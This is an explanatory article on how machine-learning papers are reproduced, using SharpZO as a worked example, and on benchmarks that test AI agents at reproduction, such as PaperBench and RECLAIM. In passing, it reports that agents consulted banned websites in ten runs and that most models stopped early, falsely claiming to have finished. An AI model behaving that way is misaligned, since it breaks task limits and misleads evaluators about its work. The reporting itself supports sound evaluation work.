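# Reproducing machine-learning papers and inventing new research: what separates the two, and what AI benchmarks of each show

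## What reproducing and inventing ask of a researcher

In machine learning, programs learn tasks from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Research in the field is mostly experimental. Researchers train models, measure what the models can do and publish the results. Reproducing a paper means obtaining its published result again, to check it or build on it. Inventing means posing a new question, or devising a new method and showing that it works. Both involve much the same daily work of reading, coding and waiting for GPUs (the processors used to train models), but they differ in how much the researcher has to decide.

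AI systems now attempt both to reproduce papers and to invent new research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) point out that many forecasts of explosive AI progress assume that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves, while most of the evidence comes from tasks with a fixed, narrow metric. What that evidence shows about AI systems' ability to do research depends on which parts of research those tasks include.

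### From question to claim

*What Will My Model Forget?*, a paper from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, is a fairly typical piece of experimental work. Developers often train a finished language model a little further, for instance to correct its mistakes, and the model may then fail on examples that it used to get right. The question is whether anyone can forecast which ones. A hypothesis is an answer that could turn out to be false. In this paper, the hypothesis is that the model's internal representations of the examples hold enough information for a forecast. The method is the procedure that applies the hypothesis. It usually involves training runs, in which a program adjusts a model's numerical weights step by step to fit some data.

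To test whether a method is an improvement, researchers choose a metric, which turns performance into a number, and use it to compare the method with a baseline, an existing or simpler method. The metric in this case is the F1 score, which is high only if the forecaster identifies most of the forgotten examples and raises few false alarms. Researchers also run ablations, in which they remove one component of the method and measure how the score changes. Removing a component called the frequency prior lowered the average F1 score in every setup. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a test in which AI systems reproduce papers, includes this finding among the results a successful attempt must show. A paper's claim is what the researchers conclude from these measurements.

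Results also depend on chance, because a training run starts from random weights and processes its data in random order. A number called the seed fixes that randomness, and changing it can change the score, sometimes by more than the improvement a paper announces. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) describes a team that reimplemented results in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and found that the seed and the scale of the rewards significantly altered how much progress there seemed to be. Careful researchers repeat a run with several seeds and report the spread.

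A finished paper rarely presents the work in the order it was done. In *Approaching Research*, a guide for his collaborators, Schaeffer warns that a project's goal is often unclear at first and changes along the way.

### Agents and the ways to test them

An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a shell, a browser and GPUs. It issues a command, reads the output and chooses the next command. The scaffold is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Another common word is harness, which *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) uses for the interface between the model and the environment in which it acts. The same model may do better or worse in another scaffold, so a test result applies to the model and scaffold together.

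A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common way of scoring, so that researchers can compare systems. In the simplest case, the scorer is a verifier, a program or fixed rule that needs no human judgement, such as a script that counts errors on data the agent has not seen. Many research tasks have no verifier, so graders either use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, or judge the work as a whole, as reviewers judge a conference paper. In what Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, the graders are researchers who have written an unpublished paper on the same question the agent worked on.

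### Who makes which decision

Researchers use inconsistent terms for repeating research. When someone writes new code from a published description and gets a similar result, *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* calls this replicability. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on the NeurIPS conference's reproducibility programme, uses "robust" for work reimplemented in new code on the same data. *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (2023) uses "independently reproducible". The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, swapped its definitions of reproducibility and replicability, according to *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023).

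Reproduction means obtaining a published paper's result again, either by running the original code or by rebuilding the method. Starace and colleagues use "replication" for rebuilding the method from the paper alone. Optimisation means raising a score that someone else has defined, by any permitted method. Invention means posing a question or devising a method that is not in the literature, and showing that it holds. Open research is work that aims at invention.

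Every project involves at least seven decisions, and the kind of work determines who makes them:

| Decision | Rerunning released code | Rebuilding from the paper | Optimisation | Open research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Original authors | Original authors | Task setter | Researcher |
| Hypothesis | Original authors | Original authors | Researcher, afresh for each attempt | Researcher |
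| Method | Original authors | Original authors in outline; researcher fills the gaps | Researcher, within the rules | Researcher |
| Experiment settings (data, model size, length of training, seeds) | Original authors | Original authors where the paper gives them; otherwise researcher | Researcher, within the budget | Researcher |
| Measure of success | Original authors | Original authors | Task setter | Researcher |
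| When to stop | Original authors: the code runs to its end | Researcher, by comparison with the published result | Researcher, by the score and the budget | Researcher, with neither a published result nor a fixed score as a guide |
| What the result means | Original authors; researcher checks that the numbers agree | Original authors; researcher explains any mismatch | Task setter's score ranks it; researcher judges whether a gain exceeds chance | Researcher, and later reviewers and the field |

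The columns are points on a scale. Falck and colleagues group tests of reproduction by what the agent is given: a finished reproduction to assess, the authors' code to run, most of an implementation with parts masked out, or only the paper. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) moves along the scale within a single project by removing first the detailed procedure and then the method.

Optimisation is the easiest column to misread. The researcher is free to try almost anything, and a strong entry can be very clever, but someone else has set the question and the measure of success. A researcher can get a long way by hill-climbing, which means making changes and keeping those that raise the score. Kirgis and colleagues list decisions that cannot be made this way: which hypotheses to consider, what evidence would settle the question, and when an approach has failed badly enough to start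 over.

Researchers call the skill behind such decisions research taste, meaning judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and what their results show. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) define it about as broadly in *TasteVal*, a test of how well models design experiments. Other definitions are narrower. *Research Taste Exercises* treats it as roughly the ability to choose good problems, and Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, defines it as judgement about questions and experiments before anyone knows the outcome. A claim that an AI system has or lacks taste may therefore concern one row of the table or several.

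### Working with a target and without one

A researcher reproducing a paper has a target that is presumably reachable, because somebody has reached it. If a rebuilt forecaster scores ten points below the published F1, the researcher knows that something is off and can look for it piece by piece, by comparing the size of the dataset with the figure in the paper, rerunning the baseline, and checking whether each ablation moves the score in the reported direction. Each intermediate number in the paper lets the researcher check one step. But the original score may have come from a lucky seed or a bug, in which case the researcher could search indefinitely. A matching score doesn't prove that the result is correct, either. As *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) explains, the same code on the same data will probably return the same result, errors included.

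Optimisation doesn't guarantee a reachable target, since the highest possible score may be unknown, but the results can still be checked. Wei observes in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* that some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to verify than to solve. A well-built optimisation task has this property, since finding a better method may take days while scoring it takes minutes.

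A researcher trying to invent a method may be working on a problem that has no solution. When a new method fails to beat the baseline, the idea may be wrong, the code may contain a bug, the settings may be poor or the experiment may be too small to show the effect. Someone reproducing a paper can usually rule out a wrong idea, but an inventor cannot, and has to decide whether another month of work is worthwhile. *Research Taste Exercises* points out that testing whether a research idea is good often takes months, so researchers get only a few pieces of feedback a year to learn from.

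Finishing an experiment does not remove the doubt, because whether a result passes its measure of success and what the result means are separate decisions. In open research, the researcher has to make both. Kanke had six AI models propose 415 small experiments from recent papers on language processing. Before each experiment ran, its proposal named a hypothesis, the closest prior work and a threshold that a stated statistic had to pass. Four of the proposals tested the same idea, that a model's own prediction errors harm its output more than random errors of the same size. Three set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth set it at 8 and failed. All three reviewers read all four results as support for the hypothesis. Over the whole study, the reviewers found the evidence informative in half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold. That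 proportion is uncertain because the reviewers were language models, but the example of the four experiments can be followed without expert knowledge.

Human reviewers do not judge papers reliably either. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, sent some papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and according to Kirgis and colleagues, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round.

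### Where the line blurs

Reproducing a vague paper can take a lot of judgement. Falck and colleagues write that a paper "lossily compresses" the research behind it. Authors leave out settings they thought obvious and choices they no longer remember making, and whoever reproduces the work has to infer them by experiment. Even prominent papers have these gaps. Starace and colleagues used 20 papers that a leading conference had selected for special presentation, and still wrote an addendum to each with clarifications from its authors.

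Limited computing power makes reproduction harder. Falck and colleagues gave their agent one hour and a seventh of a GPU to rebuild a figure, and asked for the most faithful smaller version when the full experiment would not fit. Shrinking an experiment while still testing its claim requires knowing which parts the claim depends on, so a reproduction can involve a little experimental design.

Much new work consists of known parts. Jaffe and Sherburn sorted the entries that human experts submitted to their test. A fifth followed an existing recipe with adjusted settings, 72% combined published components, and 8% changed the structure of a component. None contained a part absent from the literature. These experts were trying to raise a fixed score on a single GPU, which favors safe choices, so the figures cannot be generalized to published research as a whole. They do show that skilled people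 get far by recombining known parts. The 2026 NeurIPS guidelines count new insight into existing methods as original, and also a novel combination of existing techniques if the authors explain the reasoning behind it. Invention, as used here, includes such work if the combination is new and the researcher shows that it holds up.

Optimisation can also lead to invention. Falck and colleagues cite FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems that use an automatic score to search for better programs, as cases where improving the score required a novel and valuable insight. They add that innovations found this way tend not to generalise beyond the task.

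### Originality, importance and correctness

Research can be new without being good, though people often treat the two as the same. NeurIPS asks reviewers to consider quality (whether the work is sound and the results support the claims), significance (whether others will use it or learn from it) and originality separately. Its guidelines give the example of a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a straight line and so cannot reproduce a curved boundary. This can be proved rigorously and matters a lot, but a paper announcing it would not be original, because readers already know it or would hardly be surprised by it.

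Research can also have some of these qualities without the others. A method can be original but wrong, as when its advantage disappears with another random seed. Nobody may need a new measurement, even if it is correct. Importance can also take years to appear. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* notes, Lorentz's theory of the ether and Einstein's special relativity at first explained the known data about equally well, and only later did Einstein's prove far more fruitful.

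Some new experiments are more original than others. In Kanke's study, the AI judges found 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. The source papers were only weeks old, so "new" mostly meant that nobody had published the experiment yet, and many were follow-ups that any reader of the paper might list. When Kanke also required that an experiment go beyond its source paper and be non-obvious, 73 remained. A program's apparent discovery may also have been implicit in what it was given to start with. In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built the Automated Mathematician, a program that combined and varied simple ideas and reportedly rediscovered prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture. According to Asimov Press, many of its concepts were already implicit in the way Lenat had written mathematics into the program.

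## How a machine-learning paper is reproduced

To reproduce a paper, a researcher finds its central claim and chooses an experiment that tests it. The researcher then collects the code, data and model weights, rebuilds the software environment, and fills in the details the paper leaves out. After writing, debugging and running the code, the researcher compares the results with the paper's and explains any mismatch. If they don't match, the researcher usually goes back to the missing details or the code.

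*SharpZO* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, adapts CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions, to new image-classification tasks. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a phrase such as "a photo of a" followed by each class name. SharpZO uses prompt tuning, which adjusts the numbers that represent the phrase and leaves the model unchanged. Researchers normally do this by backpropagation, which works backwards through the model to calculate how each number affects the error, but small devices often lack the memory for it. SharpZO only runs the model forwards. It first uses an evolutionary search, which samples many candidate prompts and moves towards the better ones. It then makes finer changes by nudging the prompt in a random direction and measuring whether the error rises or falls.

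### Choosing the claim and the experiment

The SharpZO abstract claims an average gain of up to 7% over the best earlier forward-only methods. The main results cover 11 datasets and two versions of CLIP, and few people would repeat all of that to check the claim. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on reproduction, uses the reported experiment from each paper that needs the fewest resources but still establishes the central claim. For SharpZO, that experiment uses EuroSAT, a collection of satellite photographs in ten classes, with 16 training examples per class and the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. The published accuracy is 79.42%.

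They estimate that the run needs 0.07 hours on an H100, a high-end GPU. This is probably too low, because it is based on the 12.7 minutes SharpZO took on an older GPU to reach an accuracy that all the compared methods could reach. A complete run may take longer.

An experiment that takes little compute also tests less of the paper. A result on EuroSAT alone cannot confirm SharpZO's average over eleven datasets, and its 79.42% accuracy there shows an improvement only when compared with another method's score. Yang and colleagues give two EuroSAT scores for their main rival, a method called ZIP: 64.60% from ZIP's own paper and 74.19% from their own, longer run. SharpZO's advantage is therefore either 14.8 points or 5.2, so checking the improvement requires running ZIP as well.

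The researcher should decide how close is close enough before seeing any results, to avoid the temptation to be lenient. The right criterion depends on the claim. Of the 100 targets in RECLAIM, 62 are particular values, 21 require beating a stated baseline and 14 require passing a threshold. Where a paper states no tolerance for a value, Salunkhe and colleagues accept anything within 5% of it, which for SharpZO means roughly 75.4% to 83.4%. That range excludes both of ZIP's scores but still allows some mistakes. When Yang and colleagues used a simpler rule to select which numbers to adjust, accuracy fell to 76.12%, so a researcher who implemented that rule by mistake could still pass.

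### Collecting the materials

Many papers come without everything needed to repeat them. Salunkhe and colleagues ran an AI classifier on 1,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025, and it could verify what 687 of them had released. A third of those had released code, data and weights. Another 44% lacked weights, so anyone reproducing them would have to train the model first, and 13% lacked code. Released files also may not match the paper. For seven papers in the benchmark, the published model's documentation or configuration file gives a different setting.

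SharpZO's code, the EuroSAT images and the CLIP weights are all public, but the researcher still has to decide whether to look at the code. Running it is quicker than writing a new program and settles ambiguities in the paper, but The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* points out that the code may contain bugs that improve the results. It adds that if nobody can obtain a result without the authors' code, the paper may not fully describe what made the method work. One compromise is to write the program from the paper and open the authors' code only if the results differ from the published ones.

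A result can be hard to reproduce even when the data is public. If a model is trained on sixteen images from each of ten classes, its score depends partly on which 160 images were chosen. Without the original list, the researcher should draw several sets and measure how much the score varies.

The software environment consists of the programming libraries, their exact versions and the GPU drivers. Old code may fail with an obvious error on a newer library. A changed default, such as how a library resizes images, is worse because the program still runs normally but its accuracy shifts. Researchers guard against this by recording every version and packing the software into a container, which another machine can run unchanged. The container may still not work on different hardware. On the cluster that Salunkhe and colleagues used, some packages had no ready-made build for the processors. In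 that case, researchers have to compile the package from source or replace it and test the replacement.

### Filling in the details

SharpZO is well documented by the standards of the field. Yang and colleagues list many of its settings, including a step size of 0.4 for EuroSAT, a population of 40 candidate prompts and 512 trainable numbers. Someone reproducing the paper still has to make some choices. For example, the starting values are drawn from a normal distribution written as N(0, 0.02), where 0.02 could be the variance or the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the starting values are about seven times more spread out.

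The rule for switching from the evolutionary search to the finer adjustments is also ambiguous. The program switches when accuracy on a set of validation images has failed to improve by more than 0.01 for ten steps in a row. That threshold is a full percentage point if the program records accuracy as a fraction, but a hundredth of a point if it records percentages, so the switch could come at quite different times. To settle such questions, a researcher can read the authors' code or the earlier papers they built on, write to them, or try both versions in a small experiment. Such gaps are common. Salunkhe and colleagues could take the amount of computing required for their chosen experiment directly from the paper in only 20 of 100 cases.

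### Silent bugs

Many programming errors stop the program, but a silent bug lets it finish with a wrong result. The training error still falls and the accuracy looks plausible, because a model with one faulty part may still learn a good deal as training adjusts the others. Typical silent bugs include loading the wrong weights, scaling the images differently from the original paper, and accidentally including test images in the training set, which makes the score too high.

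A formula in the SharpZO paper could easily produce a silent bug. In the second stage, a mask selects half of the 512 numbers for adjustment. The printed formula estimates how to change them:

estimate = [L(w + μΩu) − L(w − μΩu)] / 2μ × u

Here w is the prompt, L the error, u a random vector, μ a small step and Ω the mask. The two measurements change only the selected numbers, but the formula multiplies the result by all of u, so a program that follows it literally will also move the unselected numbers in random directions. Multiplying by Ωu instead would leave them unchanged. Both versions would run, and the literal one would probably still learn, though with more noise, since random movements tend to cancel out over many steps. The paper's released code should show which version was used.

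The best defence against silent bugs is to compare intermediate results with the paper before trusting the final one. For SharpZO on EuroSAT, the published figures allow at least these checks:

| What to run | Published accuracy | What the check covers |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without any tuning | 47.60% | Weights, test images, class names and scoring |
| A plain evolutionary search | 70.48% | Training images and the basic search |
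| SharpZO with the simpler selection rule | 76.12% | Both stages, apart from the authors' own selection rule |
| SharpZO with its sharpness setting at 0.5 instead of 0.1 | 76.32% | Whether this setting has the reported effect |
| Complete SharpZO | 79.42% | Everything together |

The sharpness setting controls how strongly the search favours prompts that still work after a small change.

The check without tuning is especially useful because it needs no training. If it gives 37.56% instead of 47.60%, the researcher has probably loaded the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, for which Yang and colleagues report that score. The final accuracy would not have revealed the mistake, because SharpZO reaches 80.77% with ResNet-50, well within 5% of the target.

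If CLIP scores 47.60% but the plain search reaches only 60%, the fault probably lies in the training images or the search, since the weights and the scoring have already passed their check. Some checks do not need a published number. SharpZO estimates how the error responds to each of the 512 numbers by changing them one at a time. On an ordinary GPU, a researcher can calculate the same quantities exactly by backpropagation and see whether the estimates match. Omitting such comparisons was the most common mistake Salunkhe and colleagues recorded among AI agents.

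### Telling a shortfall from chance

Suppose the program passes these checks and the researcher trains it with three different seeds, getting accuracies of 78.1%, 78.9% and 79.6% (figures invented for this example). Their mean is 78.87%, which is 0.55 points below the published result.

The standard deviation measures how far individual runs typically fall from their mean. The three runs differ from their mean by −0.77, +0.03 and +0.73 points. Squaring these differences, adding them, dividing by two (one less than the number of runs) and taking the square root gives about 0.75 points. The shortfall is smaller than this ordinary variation between runs, and one run scored higher than the published result.

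Chance may also have affected the published score, which Yang and colleagues report without an error bar. If that score came from a single run with the same variability, the gap between it and the mean of three new runs would have a standard deviation of 0.75 × √(1 + 1/3), or about 0.87 points, so a gap of 0.55 points would not be unusual.

Three runs can show at most that the result is consistent with the paper, not that the two programs are equally good. They give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and a 95% interval that allows for this would include a single published run as far as 3.7 points from the new mean. A researcher would need about 30 runs of each program to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.55 points.

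The same caution applies to small differences within a paper. Yang and colleagues tried five settings for the share of numbers their selection rule removes, and accuracy ranged from 78.91% to 79.42%. If real runs vary as much as the invented ones, these results are very weak evidence that any of the five settings is better than another.

Reinforcement-learning results can vary greatly with the random seed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson et al., 2017) ran the same algorithm ten times, changing only the seed. It averaged the runs in two groups of five, and the averages looked like results from two different algorithms. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) reports that every reinforcement-learning paper Henderson and colleagues had reviewed used five seeds or fewer. Many published comparisons may therefore have used too few runs to tell whether a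 method was better or just had favorable seeds.

Authors can also report only the random seed that gives the best score. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam et al., 2017) notes that several known codebases include a routine that searches for that seed. If a published score is the best of many runs, a faithful reproduction will usually score lower.

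### Explaining a mismatch

A mean of 74% would be harder to attribute to chance if the runs had similar scores. The intermediate checks help locate the cause. If untuned CLIP and the plain search also score too low, the problem is probably in something they share with SharpZO, such as the images or the scoring. If both match the paper and only SharpZO falls short, the researcher should suspect the new parts of the method.

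Running the authors' code on the same machine narrows down the possible causes further. If it reaches 79%, the researcher's own program contains a mistake or lacks something the paper leaves out, and swapping components between the two programs one at a time should reveal which. If the authors' code also gives 74%, the cause may be the software environment, a lucky original run or an error in the published number. It is then worth writing to the authors.

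A paper sometimes reports two different figures for the same result. Yang and colleagues report 94.06% for SharpZO on a dataset of pet photographs in their main results and 93.46% in a later comparison. The discrepancy is much larger for ZIP, whose own paper reports 92.30% on a dataset of flowers, while Yang and colleagues got 73.00% when they reran it. They say they reran ZIP because the original experiments limited how many times it could query the model, but allowing more queries should hardly lower the score by 19 points. SharpZO scores 88.02% on the flowers, so the claim that it beats ZIP on all 11 datasets holds only with the rerun figures. Only further experiments could show which figure for ZIP is right.

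### How often people succeed

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to reproduce 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the original code. He succeeded with 162, or 63.5%. He counted a paper as reproduced if at least three quarters of its claims held up in his own implementation, and he judged the claims fairly generously. If a paper claimed that a method was 700 times faster, for example, 300 times was enough.

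Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which ones correlated with successful reproduction. Readability had the clearest correlation. He measured it by how many times he had to read a paper before he had implemented the whole method, and he reproduced every paper that needed only one reading. Papers that specified their hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training) were reproduced more often, as were papers with more tables, while those with more equations per page were reproduced less often. He reproduced none of the papers that needed a computer cluster. Neither the year of publication nor the release of code was significantly correlated with success.

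Raff succeeded much more often when authors replied to him. He contacted authors about 50 papers, and reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied but only one of the other 24. *Position* (2026) cites this as a rise in reproducibility to 85% when authors help, but other differences complicate the comparison. Raff often wrote because he was missing some information, so these papers were probably harder than average. He reproduced 23 of the 50, compared with 139 of the 205 papers for which he contacted no one. Authors who reply may also write clearer papers, and Raff suggests that a reply may have made him try harder.

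The overall 63.5% rate depends heavily on who was trying. Raff did all the work himself. Many of the methods were well known, he wanted them for his own software library, and he had lecture notes to guide him. His measure of readability also partly measures difficulty, since people reread a paper when their program does not work. He kept no record of why attempts failed, but from memory he lists ambiguous notation, missing steps and settings, and mathematical derivations left to the reader. He rarely suspected that a result was false.

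One of his successes took four and a half years of intermittent work. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020) reuses his data to study how long it takes to reproduce a paper, instead of classifying papers as reproducible or irreproducible. On this view, a failed attempt only shows that nobody has reproduced the paper yet.

Gundersen and Kjensmo reported a much lower figure, 26%, in 2018. They judged papers by whether details such as the method and the data were documented, and Raff objects that nobody had established whether those features affect reproduction. The 26% is better read as a measure of missing information. Salunkhe and colleagues cite this study and Pineau and colleagues' report on the 2019 NeurIPS reproducibility programme when they attribute much of the difficulty of reproducing papers to missing code, missing data and vague descriptions of experiments.

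That programme introduced a checklist for authors, which NeurIPS still uses. Authors state, among other things, whether their paper reports error bars or similar information. Yang and colleagues answered yes because their training curves show the variation, although the 79.42% has no error bar. The checklist can prompt authors to disclose more, but they may still omit what a particular reproduction needs.

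In the largest recent effort, in the summer of 2026, volunteers used AI coding agents to test papers from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of them, but only 266 papers, or 12%, were fully reproduced. At least one claim was contested or apparently false in 23% of the papers. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers.

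Comparing these figures with Raff's cannot show a decline, because he spent years on some papers, whereas Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) gives participants less than three weeks and offers them $20 of GPU credit, which buys about ten hours on an H100 at the price Salunkhe and colleagues assume. The conflicting results are perhaps more informative, because they show that one team's success or failure can be a poor guide to what the next team will find.

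### What reproduction leaves untested

A reproduction can succeed even when the original comparison was unfair, because correctly rerunning a weak baseline makes the new method look just as good as before. Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach tried to reproduce 18 papers on neural networks that recommend products or films, and found that six had compared their method with inadequate baselines. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* acknowledges that Raff's data would not necessarily expose this problem, because he tested only what each paper stated.

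Reproduction also leaves out much of the original work. Before anyone could rebuild SharpZO, Yang and colleagues had to decide that prompt tuning without backpropagation was worth studying, think of combining two kinds of search, and find settings that worked. Their paper does not show how many other ideas they tried first. It also gives reproducers a target score of 79.42%. Without that target, a researcher whose program had a silent bug and scored 74% might have assumed the method could do no better and stopped looking for errors.

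## Testing whether AI agents can reproduce papers

Some reproduction benchmarks give the agent the authors' working code, while others give it only the paper. Agents have become very good at rerunning the code, but on the available tests they still fail to do most of the work of rebuilding a method from its description.

### Running released code

In CORE-Bench, which Siegel and colleagues released in 2024, an agent gets a paper's code repository, runs the code and answers questions about the results. The benchmark includes only papers whose code already reproduces their results. Salunkhe and colleagues, citing a 2026 paper by Nadgir and colleagues, report that recent models have effectively saturated CORE-Bench, meaning that the models score so close to the maximum that its scores no longer distinguish them.

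The choice of papers helps explain this, because somebody has already confirmed a solution to every task, and no agent has to replace a missing file or work out that the published number is wrong. High scores on CORE-Bench show that agents can operate working research code. They show much less about whether agents can reproduce papers with incomplete code, and nothing about whether they can reproduce papers that come without code.

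### Rebuilding a paper from its text

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, requires the agent to write all the code itself. The agent receives one of 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning and an addendum of clarifications, but it may not look at the authors' code. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for banned websites, found 10 violations in 646 runs, and gave the offending runs a score of zero.

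The agent has to write a program and a script that regenerates the paper's results. When the attempt ends, the graders copy the submission to a fresh machine and run the script, so they can distinguish results the script produces from numbers the agent left in its files. The script may run for up to 12 hours, but the agents' scripts took 5.5 minutes on average, which suggests that most submissions ran only small experiments or none at all.

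A paper contains many results, and a single verdict on the whole would hide partial progress. Starace and colleagues therefore worked with an author of each paper to write a rubric in the form of a tree. The trunk is the whole paper, the main branches are its contributions, and each branch divides into smaller requirements until an expert could check one in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these smallest items, and each item belongs to one of three kinds:

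- Code items ask whether the program appears to implement something correctly, such as the frequency prior in *What Will My Model Forget?*.
- Execution items ask whether the script ran a particular experiment.
- Result items ask whether the output agrees with a finding in the paper, such as the effect of removing that prior.

The judge passes or fails each item, and the score of a branch is the weighted average of everything directly below it. Here is a tiny rubric for the forgetting paper, with invented weights:

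| Branch (weight) | Item (weight within the branch) | Kind | Share of total score | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method built (3) | Forecaster written (2) | Code | 30% | Yes |
| Method built (3) | Frequency prior written (1) | Code | 15% | Yes |
| Method built (3) | Baseline written (1) | Code | 15% | Yes |
| Ablation reproduced (2) | Code for removing the prior written (1) | Code | 10% | Yes |
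| Ablation reproduced (2) | Ablation run and F1 scores recorded (1) | Execution | 10% | No |
| Ablation reproduced (2) | F1 score falls in every setup (2) | Result | 20% | No |

The method branch scores 4/4, or 100%, and the ablation branch scores 1/4, or 25%. The total is (3 × 100% + 2 × 25%) / 5 = 70%, even though the agent has run no experiments. If it then runs the ablation and the F1 score rises instead of falling, the total increases to 80%. An agent can therefore score high on a rubric and still fail to reproduce the paper's main result.

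Starace and colleagues gave credit for code and execution because results are hard to match and they wanted the score to reflect gradual progress. That is reasonable for tracking how agents improve, but a PaperBench score measures how much of the work an agent has done, not the chance that it can confirm a paper's claim. Of the 8,316 items, 3,674 concern code, 4,076 concern execution, and only 566 concern results, though the items' weights affect the score more than their counts do.

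### How well the AI judge agrees with people

Grading one attempt by hand took experts tens of hours, so a language model does it instead. It grades each requirement separately, using the paper and the relevant files. To check its accuracy, Starace and colleagues graded partial reproductions of five papers by hand and compared their grades with the model's. The model they chose, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing.

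Agreement was highest on result items, at 0.94, and lowest on code items, at 0.72. Comparing two numbers is easier than reading a program to decide whether it is correct. The judge is therefore least reliable on code items, which gave the agents most of their points.

### Agents and PhD researchers in 2025

In the original tests, each agent had 12 hours and one GPU. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0%, OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and four other models scored below 10%. All the models except Claude often stopped early, claiming that they had finished or had met a problem they could not solve. Starace and colleagues then tried a scaffold that kept the model from stopping early and told it to take one step at a time. This raised o1's score to 24.4% but lowered Claude's to 16.1%, reversing their ranking.

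For comparison, eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning tried to reproduce some of the papers. On three papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, against 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead at first because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but its score mostly levelled off after the first hour. The humans began to overtake it after 24 hours.

The scores for each kind of item reveal more than the totals:

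| | Overall | Code | Execution | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, simple scaffold | 21.0% | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, no early stopping | 24.4% | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Best human attempts, three papers | 41.4% | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

The o1 agent got almost a quarter of the available credit but matched essentially none of the papers' results. The humans did not match many either, so the low scores on results partly reflect how hard it is to reproduce these papers in 48 hours on one GPU.

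The comparison with humans is rough. Humans made three attempts at each paper, and only the best attempt continued past the first week, whereas o1's scores are averages over repeated runs. The humans could also use AI assistants. Three papers are too few to establish how large the human advantage was, but these limitations less easily explain the difference in how the scores grew over time.

### Newer PaperBench scores

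*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of newer models on all 20 papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, run in the company's Codex scaffold at its highest reasoning setting, scored 29.45%. The paper's own system, AiScientist, scored 33.73% with GLM-5, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download).

AiScientist divides the work among agents that read the paper, set priorities, write code and run experiments. They keep their plans, logs and diagnoses of failures in shared files, so later agents can see what earlier ones tried. GLM-5 scored 22.58% with the simple scaffold from 2025 and about 11 points more with AiScientist. The judge was the same in both cases, so the gain comes from the scaffold. Removing the shared files lowered AiScientist's score by 6.41 points.

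Better organisation can also make reproduction cheaper. *CLEAR* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) first converts the paper being reproduced into a specification of what the program must do. A strong model then plans the work and cheaper models write the parts, so a failure in one part does not require regenerating the whole program. The system scored 29.87% at $7.91 per paper, compared with $12.20 for AiScientist with GLM-5 and $33.05 for GPT-5.5 in Codex.

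These scores are higher than those of 2025, but the difference is not a clean measure of progress because Chen and colleagues allowed 24 hours instead of 12, used a different GPU and had GPT-5.4 grade the work. On *What Will My Model Forget?*, GPT-5.5 scored 9.35%, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet had averaged 29.7% in 2025. GPT-5.5 is a much stronger model, so the reversal probably reflects a stricter judge, a different scaffold or an unlucky run. Scores can vary widely between runs, even with the same scaffold. In 2025, o3-mini scored 14.4%, 54.2% and 68.0% in three such runs on one paper.

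The leaderboard site LLM Stats lists a much higher score, 63.5%, for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, without naming the version of the benchmark. That score may be from PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version that grades only the code items, without running the code. o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev, compared with 24.4% on the full benchmark. The correlation between its scores on the two versions was only 0.48, so a high Code-Dev score is a weak sign of a high score on the full benchmark.

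### Testing agents with whatever the authors released

PaperBench withholds the authors' code from every agent, while CORE-Bench uses only papers whose code works. New papers may fall anywhere between these extremes, and Salunkhe and colleagues designed RECLAIM to cover that range. Its 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 are divided into three tiers of roughly equal size. Papers in the Run tier come with code, data and model weights. Those in the Retrain tier lack the weights, and those in the Reimplement tier lack the code.

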